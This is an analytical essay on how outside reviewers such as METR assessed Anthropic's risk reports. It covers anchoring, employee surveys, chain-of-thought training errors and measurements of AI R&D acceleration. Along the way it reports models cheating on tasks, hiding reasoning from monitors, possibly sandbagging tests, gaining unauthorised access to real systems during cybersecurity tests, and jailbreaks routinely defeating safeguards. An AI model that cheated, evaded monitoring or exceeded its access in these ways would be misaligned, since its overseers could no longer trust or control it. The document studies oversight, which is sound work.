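In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six estimated proportions over three rounds and saw one another's answers between rounds. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median error fell from 11.9 in the first round to 10.0 in the second and 9.8 in the third. Almost all of the improvement came from seeing other people's answers for the first time, so further exchanges of estimates may add little.

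People who resist changing their estimates after seeing other people's may know something the others don't. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using that resistance to improve a group's answer. Doing this with AI risk reviewers would require keeping their first estimates as well as their final ones.

Participants in these experiments saw other people's answers but not their reasons. Reasons should help more, because a reviewer can test them against the evidence, and a reviewer who has overlooked a page needs to be told about it. When Wieners took his charts to Madrid, the Spanish examiners learned which features the FBI relied on and could check them again. They raised specific objections to the match and he answered each one, but both sides kept their original verdicts.

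The OIG thought the FBI should have learned the full basis for the Spanish result before reaffirming its own conclusion, and should have given the prints to an examiner who had not yet taken a position. A developer could do the same when an outside reviewer objects to its report. Discussion is more likely to correct a mistake if at least one participant is not already committed to a position.

### Measuring the pull of a developer's draft

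To find out how far a draft anchors its reviewers, a researcher would first need to know what they would have said without it. One group could judge the evidence before seeing the developer's conclusion, and another could judge the same evidence afterwards. If chance decided who went into which group, the pull of the draft would be:

(average without the conclusion − average with it) / (average without the conclusion − developer's figure)

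In the example at the start, the reviewer would have estimated 10% on her own, the developer said 2%, and she ended up at 6%. The pull was (10 − 6) / (10 − 2), or 50%. Blinding procedures, which hide a conclusion until reviewers have judged the evidence, could supply the first average.

A strong pull may be harmless, since the developer may be right, so the researcher would also need cases with known answers, including some where the developer's conclusion was wrong. The researcher could then measure how many more dangerous models reviewers pass after reading a mistaken "low", and how many fewer false alarms they raise after reading a correct one. Pilditch and colleagues had to assume such figures in their plane-crash example.

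The researcher could also separate anchoring from the effect of the evidence by giving reviewers reports that differed only in the stated conclusion, with "low" in one copy and "moderate" in another. Reviewers who knew they were being tested might be unusually careful. Dror and colleagues' method, in which experts agree to be tested at an unknown time, would help with that.

Finding enough reviewers would be difficult. If the effect were 0.58 standard deviations, as in the legal studies with a control group, a simple comparison would need nearly 50 reviewers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Asking each reviewer to judge many short cases would reduce that number, but it would probably not identify which reviewers resist anchoring. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues used more than 50,000 estimates and found that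 existing measures of individual susceptibility are unreliable. Measuring the average effect of anchoring on a group of reviewers would be more realistic than scoring each one.

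## Reviews based on the developer's own documents

Reviewers of real risk reports get much more than a single number. METR has reviewed two Anthropic reports on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acts on its own in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. Both times, METR knew the company's conclusion from the start, but it also received a lot of the evidence and could ask questions. It found many weak arguments, but it didn't challenge a statement about training that turned out to be wrong.

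### How METR reviewed the pilot report

In the pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) considered nine pathways to harm, most of them inside the company itself. It relied on three general claims about the model:

- It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks.
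- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one interaction to the next.

The report was practice, since Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold at which company policy would have required one. Anthropic therefore had less to lose from an unfavourable review than it might in future.

METR's review officially began on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic gave a small METR team an unredacted draft. A few METR staff had already commented informally on earlier drafts. The team also received samples of data from Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour, and Anthropic's internal evidence that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic let the team question its staff in a shared Slack channel and talk to Apollo Research, another outside group, which had tested an early version of the model.

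Shortly afterwards, Anthropic sent METR the internal team's draft review, so METR knew what both the developer and the other reviewer thought long before it finished its own assessment.

METR asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on. For each one, Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm it and briefly explain why. One assumption was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly hide a dangerous ability. Another was that METR knew about every unusual feature that would make the model much more capable. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees see the document, since they might notice a wrong answer. METR later published the questions but not the answers. A checklist like this usefully makes shared premises explicit, but the developer is still the only source for them.

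To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers with relevant knowledge, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published its review, METR had interviewed only one employee. It noticed no substantial inconsistency between the company's answers and what that person believed.

In *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, an outside reader thought such interviews were a good way to ease the worry that developers might lie about their safety testing. Several interviews could help, but one would do little. Suppose one relevant employee in five knows something that contradicts the company's answers and would say so. One interview would have a 20% chance of revealing the problem, five would have a 67% chance, and ten would have an 89% chance. Interviews are also better at exposing lies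 than mistakes, because an employee who shares the company's mistaken belief will confirm it.

METR asked for more detail on five subjects:

- how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors
- some deceptive behaviour in early versions of the model
- how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models
- whether training had affected the model's written reasoning
- whether any employee had reported concerns as a whistleblower

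Anthropic responded on all five, but METR could not directly verify the estimates of computation. METR also considered testing Anthropic's monitors on METR's own collection of examples of bad behaviour by AI models. After consulting Anthropic's researchers, it decided that this would probably not be useful, because the monitors were meant to detect different behaviours. That may well be right, but it meant the review included no new test of METR's own. METR did have some separate evidence from its earlier measurements of the length of tasks Claude models can complete.

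### The objections to the pilot report

METR rated 16 of the report's claims. It agreed with 14 and "mostly" agreed with two, that the model couldn't reliably hide its reasoning and that it was unlikely to have persistent dangerous goals. It also listed nine minor issues and three significant ones. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim without changing the report's main conclusion.

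One significant concern for METR was that the model might hide bad aims without writing about them, either naturally or because training had taught it to. Another was that Anthropic had been too confident in ruling out that the model behaved well only because it recognised tests. METR also complained that Anthropic had not explained how hard some kinds of sabotage would be, which depends on the company's precautions.

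One of the minor issues was an argument that METR thought provided almost no support. Anthropic had pointed out that users could easily trick Opus 4 into misbehaving, and took this as a sign that the model was unreliable at complex tasks. METR replied that being easy to trick has little to do with ability. METR also gave little weight to the fact that Anthropic's auditors had found faults planted in other models. Those faults were common and easy to trigger, so finding them is weak evidence that the auditors would find a subtle one.

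Ten of METR's 12 issues concerned reasoning, and two concerned missing or unclear information. This fits the earlier argument that a second reading of the same evidence mainly helps to check whether the conclusion follows from it.

Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote the internal review. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman, the report's lead author, said the internal team had all the same information, checked the facts and did its own analysis of many of the results. He said the team disputed some of the report's framings but agreed with its conclusion, and that METR also disagreed on details but not on the conclusion. Bowman and colleagues said they largely agreed with both reviews, though not with every concern.

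Any objection that both reviewers raised is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently, because METR had read the internal team's draft. METR's questions were more useful where they uncovered something the internal team had missed. In the clearest case, Anthropic acknowledged that a misunderstanding about the model's training became clear only when METR asked about it, even though the internal team had been checking the same facts.

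An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones. Some issues in the final version were new, so the revisions must have removed at least eight minor issues and three significant ones. Anthropic changed the report in response to many of METR's points and answered others in conversation or in writing.

A useful review should reduce the number of issues, but the reduction also means that the two documents agree partly because each side revised its text in response to the other. For the pilot, METR published the earlier totals but not the earlier review, so readers can't tell which of the review's objections led to better evidence rather than just better wording.

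METR ultimately agreed that the risk was low, or "very low" in a more detailed passage, and that the evidence was strong enough overall to support this conclusion. But it gave two further reasons for not worrying more about its own objections: its experience with previous models and the limited abilities of Opus 4. Both reasons were available before the report existed, so METR's agreement is better evidence about the report than about the model.

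### A wrong answer about training

Claude models can write a chain of thought, which is their reasoning before an answer. Reviewers can read it for signs of what a model intends. This works best if nobody has trained the model to make this reasoning look good.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the scorer can see the chain of thought and gives lower scores to attempts in which the model writes about cheating, the model could learn either to stop cheating or to cheat without writing about it. In both cases, its chain of thought would show fewer signs of cheating.

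METR's checklist covered this possibility. Anthropic first answered that the training pressure on the chain of thought had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. In the published version, Anthropic admits that training probably discouraged Opus 4 from revealing harmful information in its reasoning. It attributed the mistake to "internal miscommunications".

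The correction strengthened METR's objection that the model might hide bad aims without writing about them. It also affected what Anthropic did next, though the company had already begun to avoid this kind of pressure in two newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic credited METR with speeding up some of the changes.

Anthropic already had the facts, and METR's request for details made someone there look for them. Asking a company how it knows something can be much more useful than asking it to confirm that it is true. The outside reader took the episode as proof that "the system works", which is fair in this case, but it worked because Anthropic investigated properly and reported a result that weakened its own argument. A less careful or less honest developer could have repeated its first answer, and METR would have had little way to find out.

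### The review of Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 again concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible". METR received the report on 11 February and sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March, and METR updated its review by the next day. As before, METR saw the unredacted text and the internal team's draft review. METR asked about more than two dozen points, but its account of the process does not mention a checklist or staff interviews.

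METR agreed with the overall conclusion again, but it agreed with fewer of the claims behind it:

| METR's verdicts | Pilot report, final review | Opus 4.6, February | Opus 4.6, March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims rated | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| "Agree" | 14 | 9 | 10 |
| "Mostly agree" | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| "Uncertain" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Significant issues | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Minor issues | 9 | 15 | 9 |

METR fully agreed with 14 of the 16 claims it rated in 2025 and with nine of 15 in 2026. The claims were not the same in both years, so the totals are only roughly comparable, but the 2026 result is clearly a weaker endorsement. Someone who read only the overall verdicts would think that METR was equally satisfied in both years.

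METR was unsure of the claim that Opus 4.6 very probably could not hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It expected models to recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, and it knew of bad behaviour the tests had missed. Some of this evidence came from METR's own measurements of how long a task each model could complete, during which it found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor. The comparison is rough because METR used different software and different cheating-detection methods for the two models. But Anthropic had not supplied these results, so they gave METR a partial check on the company's tests.

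METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. The company relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Originally, three had said this was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them. If a company asks only the people with worrying answers to reconsider, any changes will make the result more reassuring.

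Anthropic also gave METR information that it had left out of the report. For example, it told METR that an experiment on whether the model could secretly complete an extra task was flawed and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected errors. This was sensible, because a mistake in one experiment is evidence about how carefully a company runs the rest.

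Anthropic's private answers led METR to drop three issues and downgrade another from significant to minor. These answers probably made METR's review more accurate. But readers can't judge most of them, so on those points they are trusting METR's judgment of what Anthropic told it.

After the March revision, METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones. It fully agreed that Anthropic's training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals, but was still uncertain whether such a model could hide them. METR (2026) published both reviews and recommended the February one, because it covers the report as METR first received it. Publishing both was an improvement on the pilot, because readers can see which objections METR raised before Anthropic had a chance to respond and which remained afterward.

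### What weeks of public use added

METR said it was more confident in its verdict because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new abilities appearing. This evidence did not depend on Anthropic's tests or on its account of them.

It is hard to know how strong the evidence was. In the earlier worked example, a model with one "low" verdict had a 3.4% chance of being dangerous. Suppose 30% of dangerous models would cause a noticeable incident within a few weeks of release, and safe models never would. A few weeks without incidents would then lower the chance of danger to 2.4%. If only 5% of dangerous models would cause an incident so soon, the chance would barely change.

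The true figure may be nearer 5% for the dangers in this report. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could in principle hold off acting for months to avoid getting caught, although Anthropic thought this very unlikely for current models. Several of the pathways also involve work inside Anthropic, where the public would not see an incident. And evidence from public use comes too late to help a company decide whether to release the model.

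### The chain of thought exposed in training

On 7 April 2026, about five weeks after METR updated its review, Anthropic disclosed a technical error in how it trained a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. In about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (single attempts at a training task), the scoring code had access to the model's chain of thought. The error affected only office work, tasks that involved operating a computer's graphical interface, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks.

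The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic did not give a percentage for either. It also did not know how far the error had changed the way Mythos Preview reasons. If the scorer was a program that checks only the final answer, access to the reasoning would not affect the score. But in some episodes the scorer was a model trained to judge which responses people would prefer, and it could easily have given higher scores to responses whose reasoning looked good.

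In the report on Opus 4.6, by contrast, Anthropic had written that it did not train models in ways that would directly encourage their reasoning to look any particular way. It mentioned one indirect influence. Early in training, Opus 4.6 had learned from the transcripts of older models, and some of the earliest models in that chain had faced pressure to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

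METR did not question the statement in either of its reviews, although it raised a minor issue with the sentence just before. There, Anthropic argued that a reassuring result in mathematics would probably apply to other subjects. METR disagreed because a model might benefit more from hiding its reasoning when deciding whether to cheat than when solving equations. METR could tell that this argument was weak by thinking about it, but it could not have found the training error that way, because the statement that followed was plausible.

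Still, METR had some reason to ask, because it had already caught Anthropic in a mistake on the same subject in 2025. Its question then prompted an investigation, and asking again might have prompted another. But if nobody at Anthropic knew about the error, honest answers from the company or from employees in interviews would have repeated the same mistaken belief. To find the error, someone had to look at what the scoring code received.

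### Whether the conclusions depended on the error

METR had already accounted for the correction about Opus 4 in its verdict on the pilot report. The verdict relied mainly on the model's limited abilities and on experience with earlier models, so it did not depend on the chain of thought being a faithful record.

The case for Opus 4.6 is less simple. Anthropic wrote that it had little confidence that any leading model gives a complete and accurate picture of its reasoning. It relied instead on the weaker claim that the model can't think step by step about a subject at length without some of that thinking appearing in the text. To test this, Anthropic replaced the model's written reasoning with a paraphrase, and the model solved mathematics problems just as well. If the model had been using the exact wording as a code for hidden thoughts, the paraphrase should have disrupted them. The training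 error does not undermine that test.

However, the error weakens some of Anthropic's other evidence. For example, the company reported that the bad behaviour it knew about involved no apparent attempts to hide what was happening from a monitor that could read the model's reasoning. That is less reassuring if training might have taught the model what to leave out of its reasoning.

METR's overall verdict did not depend much on the mistaken statement either. METR was already uncertain whether the model could hide its goals, and it wanted Anthropic to measure directly what the model could do without writing down its reasoning. METR's own early results suggested that the previous model, Opus 4.5, could sometimes evade monitoring with written reasoning switched off.

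METR had also asked whether Opus 4.6 wrote about its decisions to cheat in one of Anthropic's tests, and Anthropic replied that the model generally did. This is mild evidence that training had not taught the model to keep quiet about cheating. It is better evidence than a promise about how the company trains its models, because it concerns what this model did after the error occurred.

The conclusion that Opus 4.6 posed very low risk therefore probably still holds. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings, from "very low" in February to "low" in August 2026. But Anthropic's August report covers newer models, so it does not show that METR was wrong about Opus 4.6.

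A similar error would do much more damage to a risk report that relied heavily on reading the chain of thought. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and reading the chain of thought would expose 80% of dangerous models. Finding nothing suspicious would then lower the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 2.2%. If a training error meant that reading the chain of thought exposed only 50% of dangerous models, the correct figure would be 5.3%. A developer and two reviewers who did not know about the error could all arrive at 2.2%, and a reader could not tell from their agreement that the risk was more than twice as high.

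### Redwood Research's criticism

In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, strongly criticized the error. "CoT" stands for chain of thought. Redwood counted three incidents: the misunderstanding about Opus 4, the error that affected Mythos Preview, and a separate, smaller error in the training of Opus 4.6. Anthropic had disclosed the smaller error in the system card for Opus 4.6, a document about the model's abilities and safety that METR also used in its review. The smaller error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Redwood argued that after noticing it, Anthropic should have changed its procedures to prevent similar errors.

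Redwood was mainly concerned about future models. If a company can't be sure that it trained a model as intended, its safety tests may be misleading, and this will matter more as models become more dangerous and do more of the development work.

However, Redwood conceded that Anthropic's risk case did not rely much on reading the chain of thought, so Anthropic had not made protecting it a top priority, and Redwood did not regard the incidents as typical of the company's safety work. Redwood also praised Anthropic for disclosing them. In its view, the main effect so far was that people have somewhat less reason to trust the written reasoning of models that aren't very dangerous anyway.

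Redwood also distinguished between how willing a model is to write down its thoughts and how much it needs to write them down to complete a task. It thought this kind of training mostly affects willingness. If so, the weaker claim in Anthropic's report is fairly safe, because it concerns what the model needs to write down. But a model could still leave out simple thoughts it doesn't need to write down, such as a decision to cheat, and METR had been worried about such omissions.

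Redwood's criticism was not completely separate from the people it criticised. Redwood thanked Fabien Roger, who co-wrote Anthropic's pilot report, for feedback on the criticism. It also relied on information that Anthropic had chosen to disclose, without which Redwood would have had no error to write about.

Redwood's most useful suggestion for reviewers was to check random examples of exactly what the scoring code received. It estimated that someone who knew what to look for could have noticed the larger error in a few hours by checking 100 of them. Redwood was speculating about the company's internal systems, but the arithmetic supports a sample of that size. If 8% of examples contain the chain of thought, a sample of 100 has a more than 99.9% chance of including at least one. If 1% do, the chance is 63%. The smaller error would have been much harder to find this way, because at a rate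 of 0.01%, a reviewer would need to check about 30,000 examples to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

A computer could check far more examples than a person can. Redwood suggested changing the chain of thought in a completed attempt, leaving everything else the same, and seeing whether the score changes. If it does, the scorer must have access to the reasoning. This test could be practical for an outside reviewer to request, because the developer could run it on its own systems and share the results without releasing the model's training data.

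## Reviews in which outsiders collected their own evidence

METR based both of its sabotage reviews mostly on material that Anthropic gave it. But in a May 2026 review of another of the company's claims about Claude Opus 4.6, METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and agreed with the conclusion largely because of what it knew from other sources.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The worry is that a model that can do research without people could advance a dangerous field, including AI itself, faster than anyone could make it safe. Anthropic looked mainly at AI research, which it understands best, and treated it as an early proxy for other fields. Its models had already reached the top of the scale on most of its tests of independent work, so those tests could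 no longer rule much out. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

### The survey of 16 employees

On the survey's main question, five participants first answered that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that none of the survey's participants thought so. It explained that the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

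However, METR learned in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different", which may be true, but it had counted a missing answer as a "no". The correct result was 15 answers of "unlikely" and one blank. METR called this a significant issue in its original review. It dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report, but recommended that people read the original.

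Even 16 clear answers would have supported only a weak conclusion. The lowest option on the form was "below 50%", so an employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would have ticked the same box. Anthropic needed to show that the risk was very low, and these answers could not show that. METR suggested adding a "below 1%" option or letting people write in any percentage.

The sample was also small. If one employee in ten had good reason to think the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would miss all of them 19% of the time.

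METR also thought the survey's wording could anchor the replies. Employees read at the start of the survey that it was one of Anthropic's main inputs for ruling a higher level of danger in or out. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Nobody measured this phrase's effect, and the experiments on sentencing and estimation mostly used numbers as anchors. METR considered the wording a minor issue. It also had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five employees it contacted, although METR saw only summaries of those conversations.

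A more basic doubt was whether employees can judge such things at all. METR's trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of what people say about AI's effect on their own work. In a 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. If Anthropic's staff overrated AI in the same way, the survey would have exaggerated the model's abilities, so this is a reason to distrust the survey but not to think that it was too reassuring.

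METR's remaining objections were about Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had argued that the model could not fully automate research, but a model could be dangerous without doing that. If models wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the overall direction, AI could still advance much faster. METR was therefore uncertain whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low. It also wanted an explicit argument that AI research would be automated before research in areas such as biological weapons.

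### The same conclusion from other evidence

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the original report's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in that report. It agreed because it also had its own measurements of how long a software task the Claude models could complete, which it had made for other purposes, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated any risky field of science. Anthropic had also privately supplied some useful evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, but METR did not think this was enough without the outside evidence.

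When two people read one report and both accept it, their agreement depends on that report. METR would still have agreed in May without the report, because it also had outside evidence. For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model can automate research. Suppose the survey result is 1.5 times as likely if the model can't do so as if it can, and METR's outside evidence is five times as likely. If the errors in the two are unrelated, together they reduce the chance to 1.5%. If Anthropic then withdrew the survey, the outside evidence alone would put the chance at 2.2%. If METR had relied only on the survey, withdrawing it would return the chance to 10%.

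These figures are invented, but they show why a reader might learn more from "we agree, though the report does not establish it" than from a plain endorsement. METR found both that the report was weak and that the model was probably not dangerous in this way.

The public record is also better evidence here than it was for sabotage, which a model could put off for months. If a model could do a researcher's job, many users would try to get it to do so because that would be very useful to them, and they would talk about it if they succeeded.

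METR's outside evidence has two weaknesses. First, it came from software tasks, whereas Anthropic's claim covered research in every field, and METR acknowledged that it lacked the expertise to look deeply into fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Second, a model that deliberately did badly on tests could have misled both METR and Anthropic. Public use makes this less likely, because the model would have had to hide the same ability from its users.

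### Two reviews of the August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next risk report, which is 186 pages long, on 14 August 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence than before. METR reviewed the report's section on misalignment in October and its section on automated research in November.

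| | October review | November review |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Automated research |
| Sources | Anthropic's internal version of the report | A private version of the report, internal data and about 15 interviews |
| Time inside the company | None | About eleven weeks |
| Redactions by Anthropic | None | Most of the key evidence in an accompanying assessment |

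Jurkovic and colleagues called their October review "relatively lightweight". They had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced its new arrangements for independent evaluators, so they did not get the access those arrangements provide. They made small changes after Anthropic commented on the text but kept all their conclusions.

A reviewer in this position can still test how the argument fits together. For example, Anthropic claimed that its models were very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affected their behaviour generally. It supported this with four arguments. Experience with earlier models and an assessment of the current ones each made such misalignment "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately adversarial training and the details of how Anthropic had trained these models each made it "somewhat unlikely".

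Four moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they are reasonably separate. If the chance of this kind of misalignment starts at 20% and each argument alone would double the odds against it, four separate arguments would reduce the chance to 1.5%. If they overlapped so much that they counted as only two, the chance would be 5.9%. The assessments of earlier models and of the current ones could overlap in this way, because a model that recognises tests would undermine both. A careful reader can raise this problem from the report alone, but would need the transcripts to find out how often the models recognised the tests.

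### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR based its November review on a much larger project examining how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes that project. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, doing about as much work as two and a half full-time employees. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

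METR called its access to Anthropic's internal data unprecedented. The data included scores for unreleased models, the company's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and its forecasts for a future model. But METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models themselves (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

The main measurement used an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. The research group Epoch AI first developed the index, and Anthropic has its own version. METR compared how fast the index rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast it had risen since then.

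| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress in one year. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Only the first is a reason to think 1.9 is too high.

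METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It was much less sure of its guess that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast.

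The access clearly affected the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that there had been one sudden jump and no lasting change of pace. The scores of unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. He also writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. If so, its estimate is more persuasive than one that confirmed what the team already believed.

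### Whether Anthropic had crossed its warning threshold

METR reviewed the August report and agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Crossing it requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress twice as fast as its fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

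The public version of Anthropic's August report described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version, which METR read, was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that the acceleration was 1.97 by one leading indicator. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

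Anthropic and METR therefore described nearly the same number differently, much as some of the teams in the brain-scan study did. METR's own estimate has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure could be above or below two. "Plausible" describes that evidence fairly, and "not yet" makes it sound more certain than it was.

The wording matters because Anthropic's policy requires outside review when two conditions are both met, and crossing the threshold is one of them. The company therefore had an interest in whether the threshold was judged to have been crossed. A reviewer who had seen only the public report could have objected that it didn't support such a firm statement, but would not have known that Anthropic itself had doubts.

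In early November, Anthropic stated in the filing for its planned sale of shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. METR and Anthropic came closer to agreeing on the conclusion, but not on the date or the evidence. They also didn't reach the conclusion independently, since METR had spent eleven weeks at the company and published its assessment five days before the amendment.

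Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, read the public version of the assessment and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her agreement adds little evidence about the pace of progress, because the assessment was her main source for it. But she also tried to check whether the figure made sense. Models improve because developers use more computing power and researchers find better methods. If computing power grows at its old rate, researchers have to find better methods two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.

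Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter equally, so speeding up discoveries by some factor with the same experiments requires multiplying labour by the square of that factor. For a two- to threefold speed-up, AI would need to multiply researchers' labour by four to nine. She raised this to about ten because discoveries become harder as the easy ones run out. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

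She found this match surprisingly good, but it is a weak check because her assumptions could have produced four as easily as ten, and she calls the result very uncertain. The staff figure is also a self-report of the kind METR distrusted in May. Still, it is somewhat reassuring that two rough methods did not give very different answers.

### More access to the developer's data

Working inside a company does not by itself give a reviewer separate evidence. METR chose its own questions and did its own interviews and analysis, but most of the numbers came from Anthropic. If the company had run a benchmark incorrectly, METR's 1.9 would contain the same error. METR could look for inconsistencies in the data, which someone reading a finished report cannot do, but it could not make up for data it never saw. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through the project Anthropic dropped a planned check of how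 it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion.

Before the assessment was published, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. It also disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Another expert might therefore interpret it differently, but nobody outside the two organisations can examine it. The public now has a better-informed reviewer than in October, but must take more of the reviewer's conclusions on trust.

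The October and November reviews cover different questions, so comparing them is not a fair test of what access adds. The speed of progress can be measured from test scores, but hidden misalignment may not show up in them. A fair test would need one group to review a section from the report alone and another to review the same section with full access. METR's May review comes closest to this, because METR stated what it would have concluded from the report alone. Additional evidence can make a reviewer more or less worried. In May, it made METR less worried about the model, while in November it gave METR reason to think that Anthropic was closer to danger than its public report suggested.

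When METR (2026) assessed the research abilities of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on scores that Anthropic supplied for 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten working days to run a few tests of its own, including an open-ended research task and a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR controlled the tasks and the scoring, so a mistake in Anthropic's benchmarks could not have affected these results. But with only a few tests in ten days, METR could more easily have failed to bring out an ability than a team with months to try.

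Tests of released models need less cooperation. Two weeks after the assessment of Anthropic, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports its own tests of public models. Its conclusion fits the earlier one. METR also found that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure. These tests can't replace the internal data, because they leave out the unreleased models that made the acceleration at Anthropic visible.

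A request for raw records can uncover a problem before the reviewer has read any of them. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts, and the company noticed the omission only in August, while gathering records to share with METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

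Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. A reviewer who had only the July account might never have suspected a fourth incident. METR's review was useful here because it gave Anthropic a reason to search its own files again.

### Tests by governments and by a rival

Reviewers can also start by testing the model themselves instead of reviewing the developer's evidence. In November 2024, the UK and US governments' AI safety institutes published the results of a joint test of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, done before its release. Each ran its own tests of the model's abilities in biology, cybersecurity and software development. They also tried to get past its safeguards with "jailbreaks", prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The US institute used publicly known jailbreaks, while the UK institute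 also used some it had developed privately. Both found that they could routinely get past the safeguards they tested.

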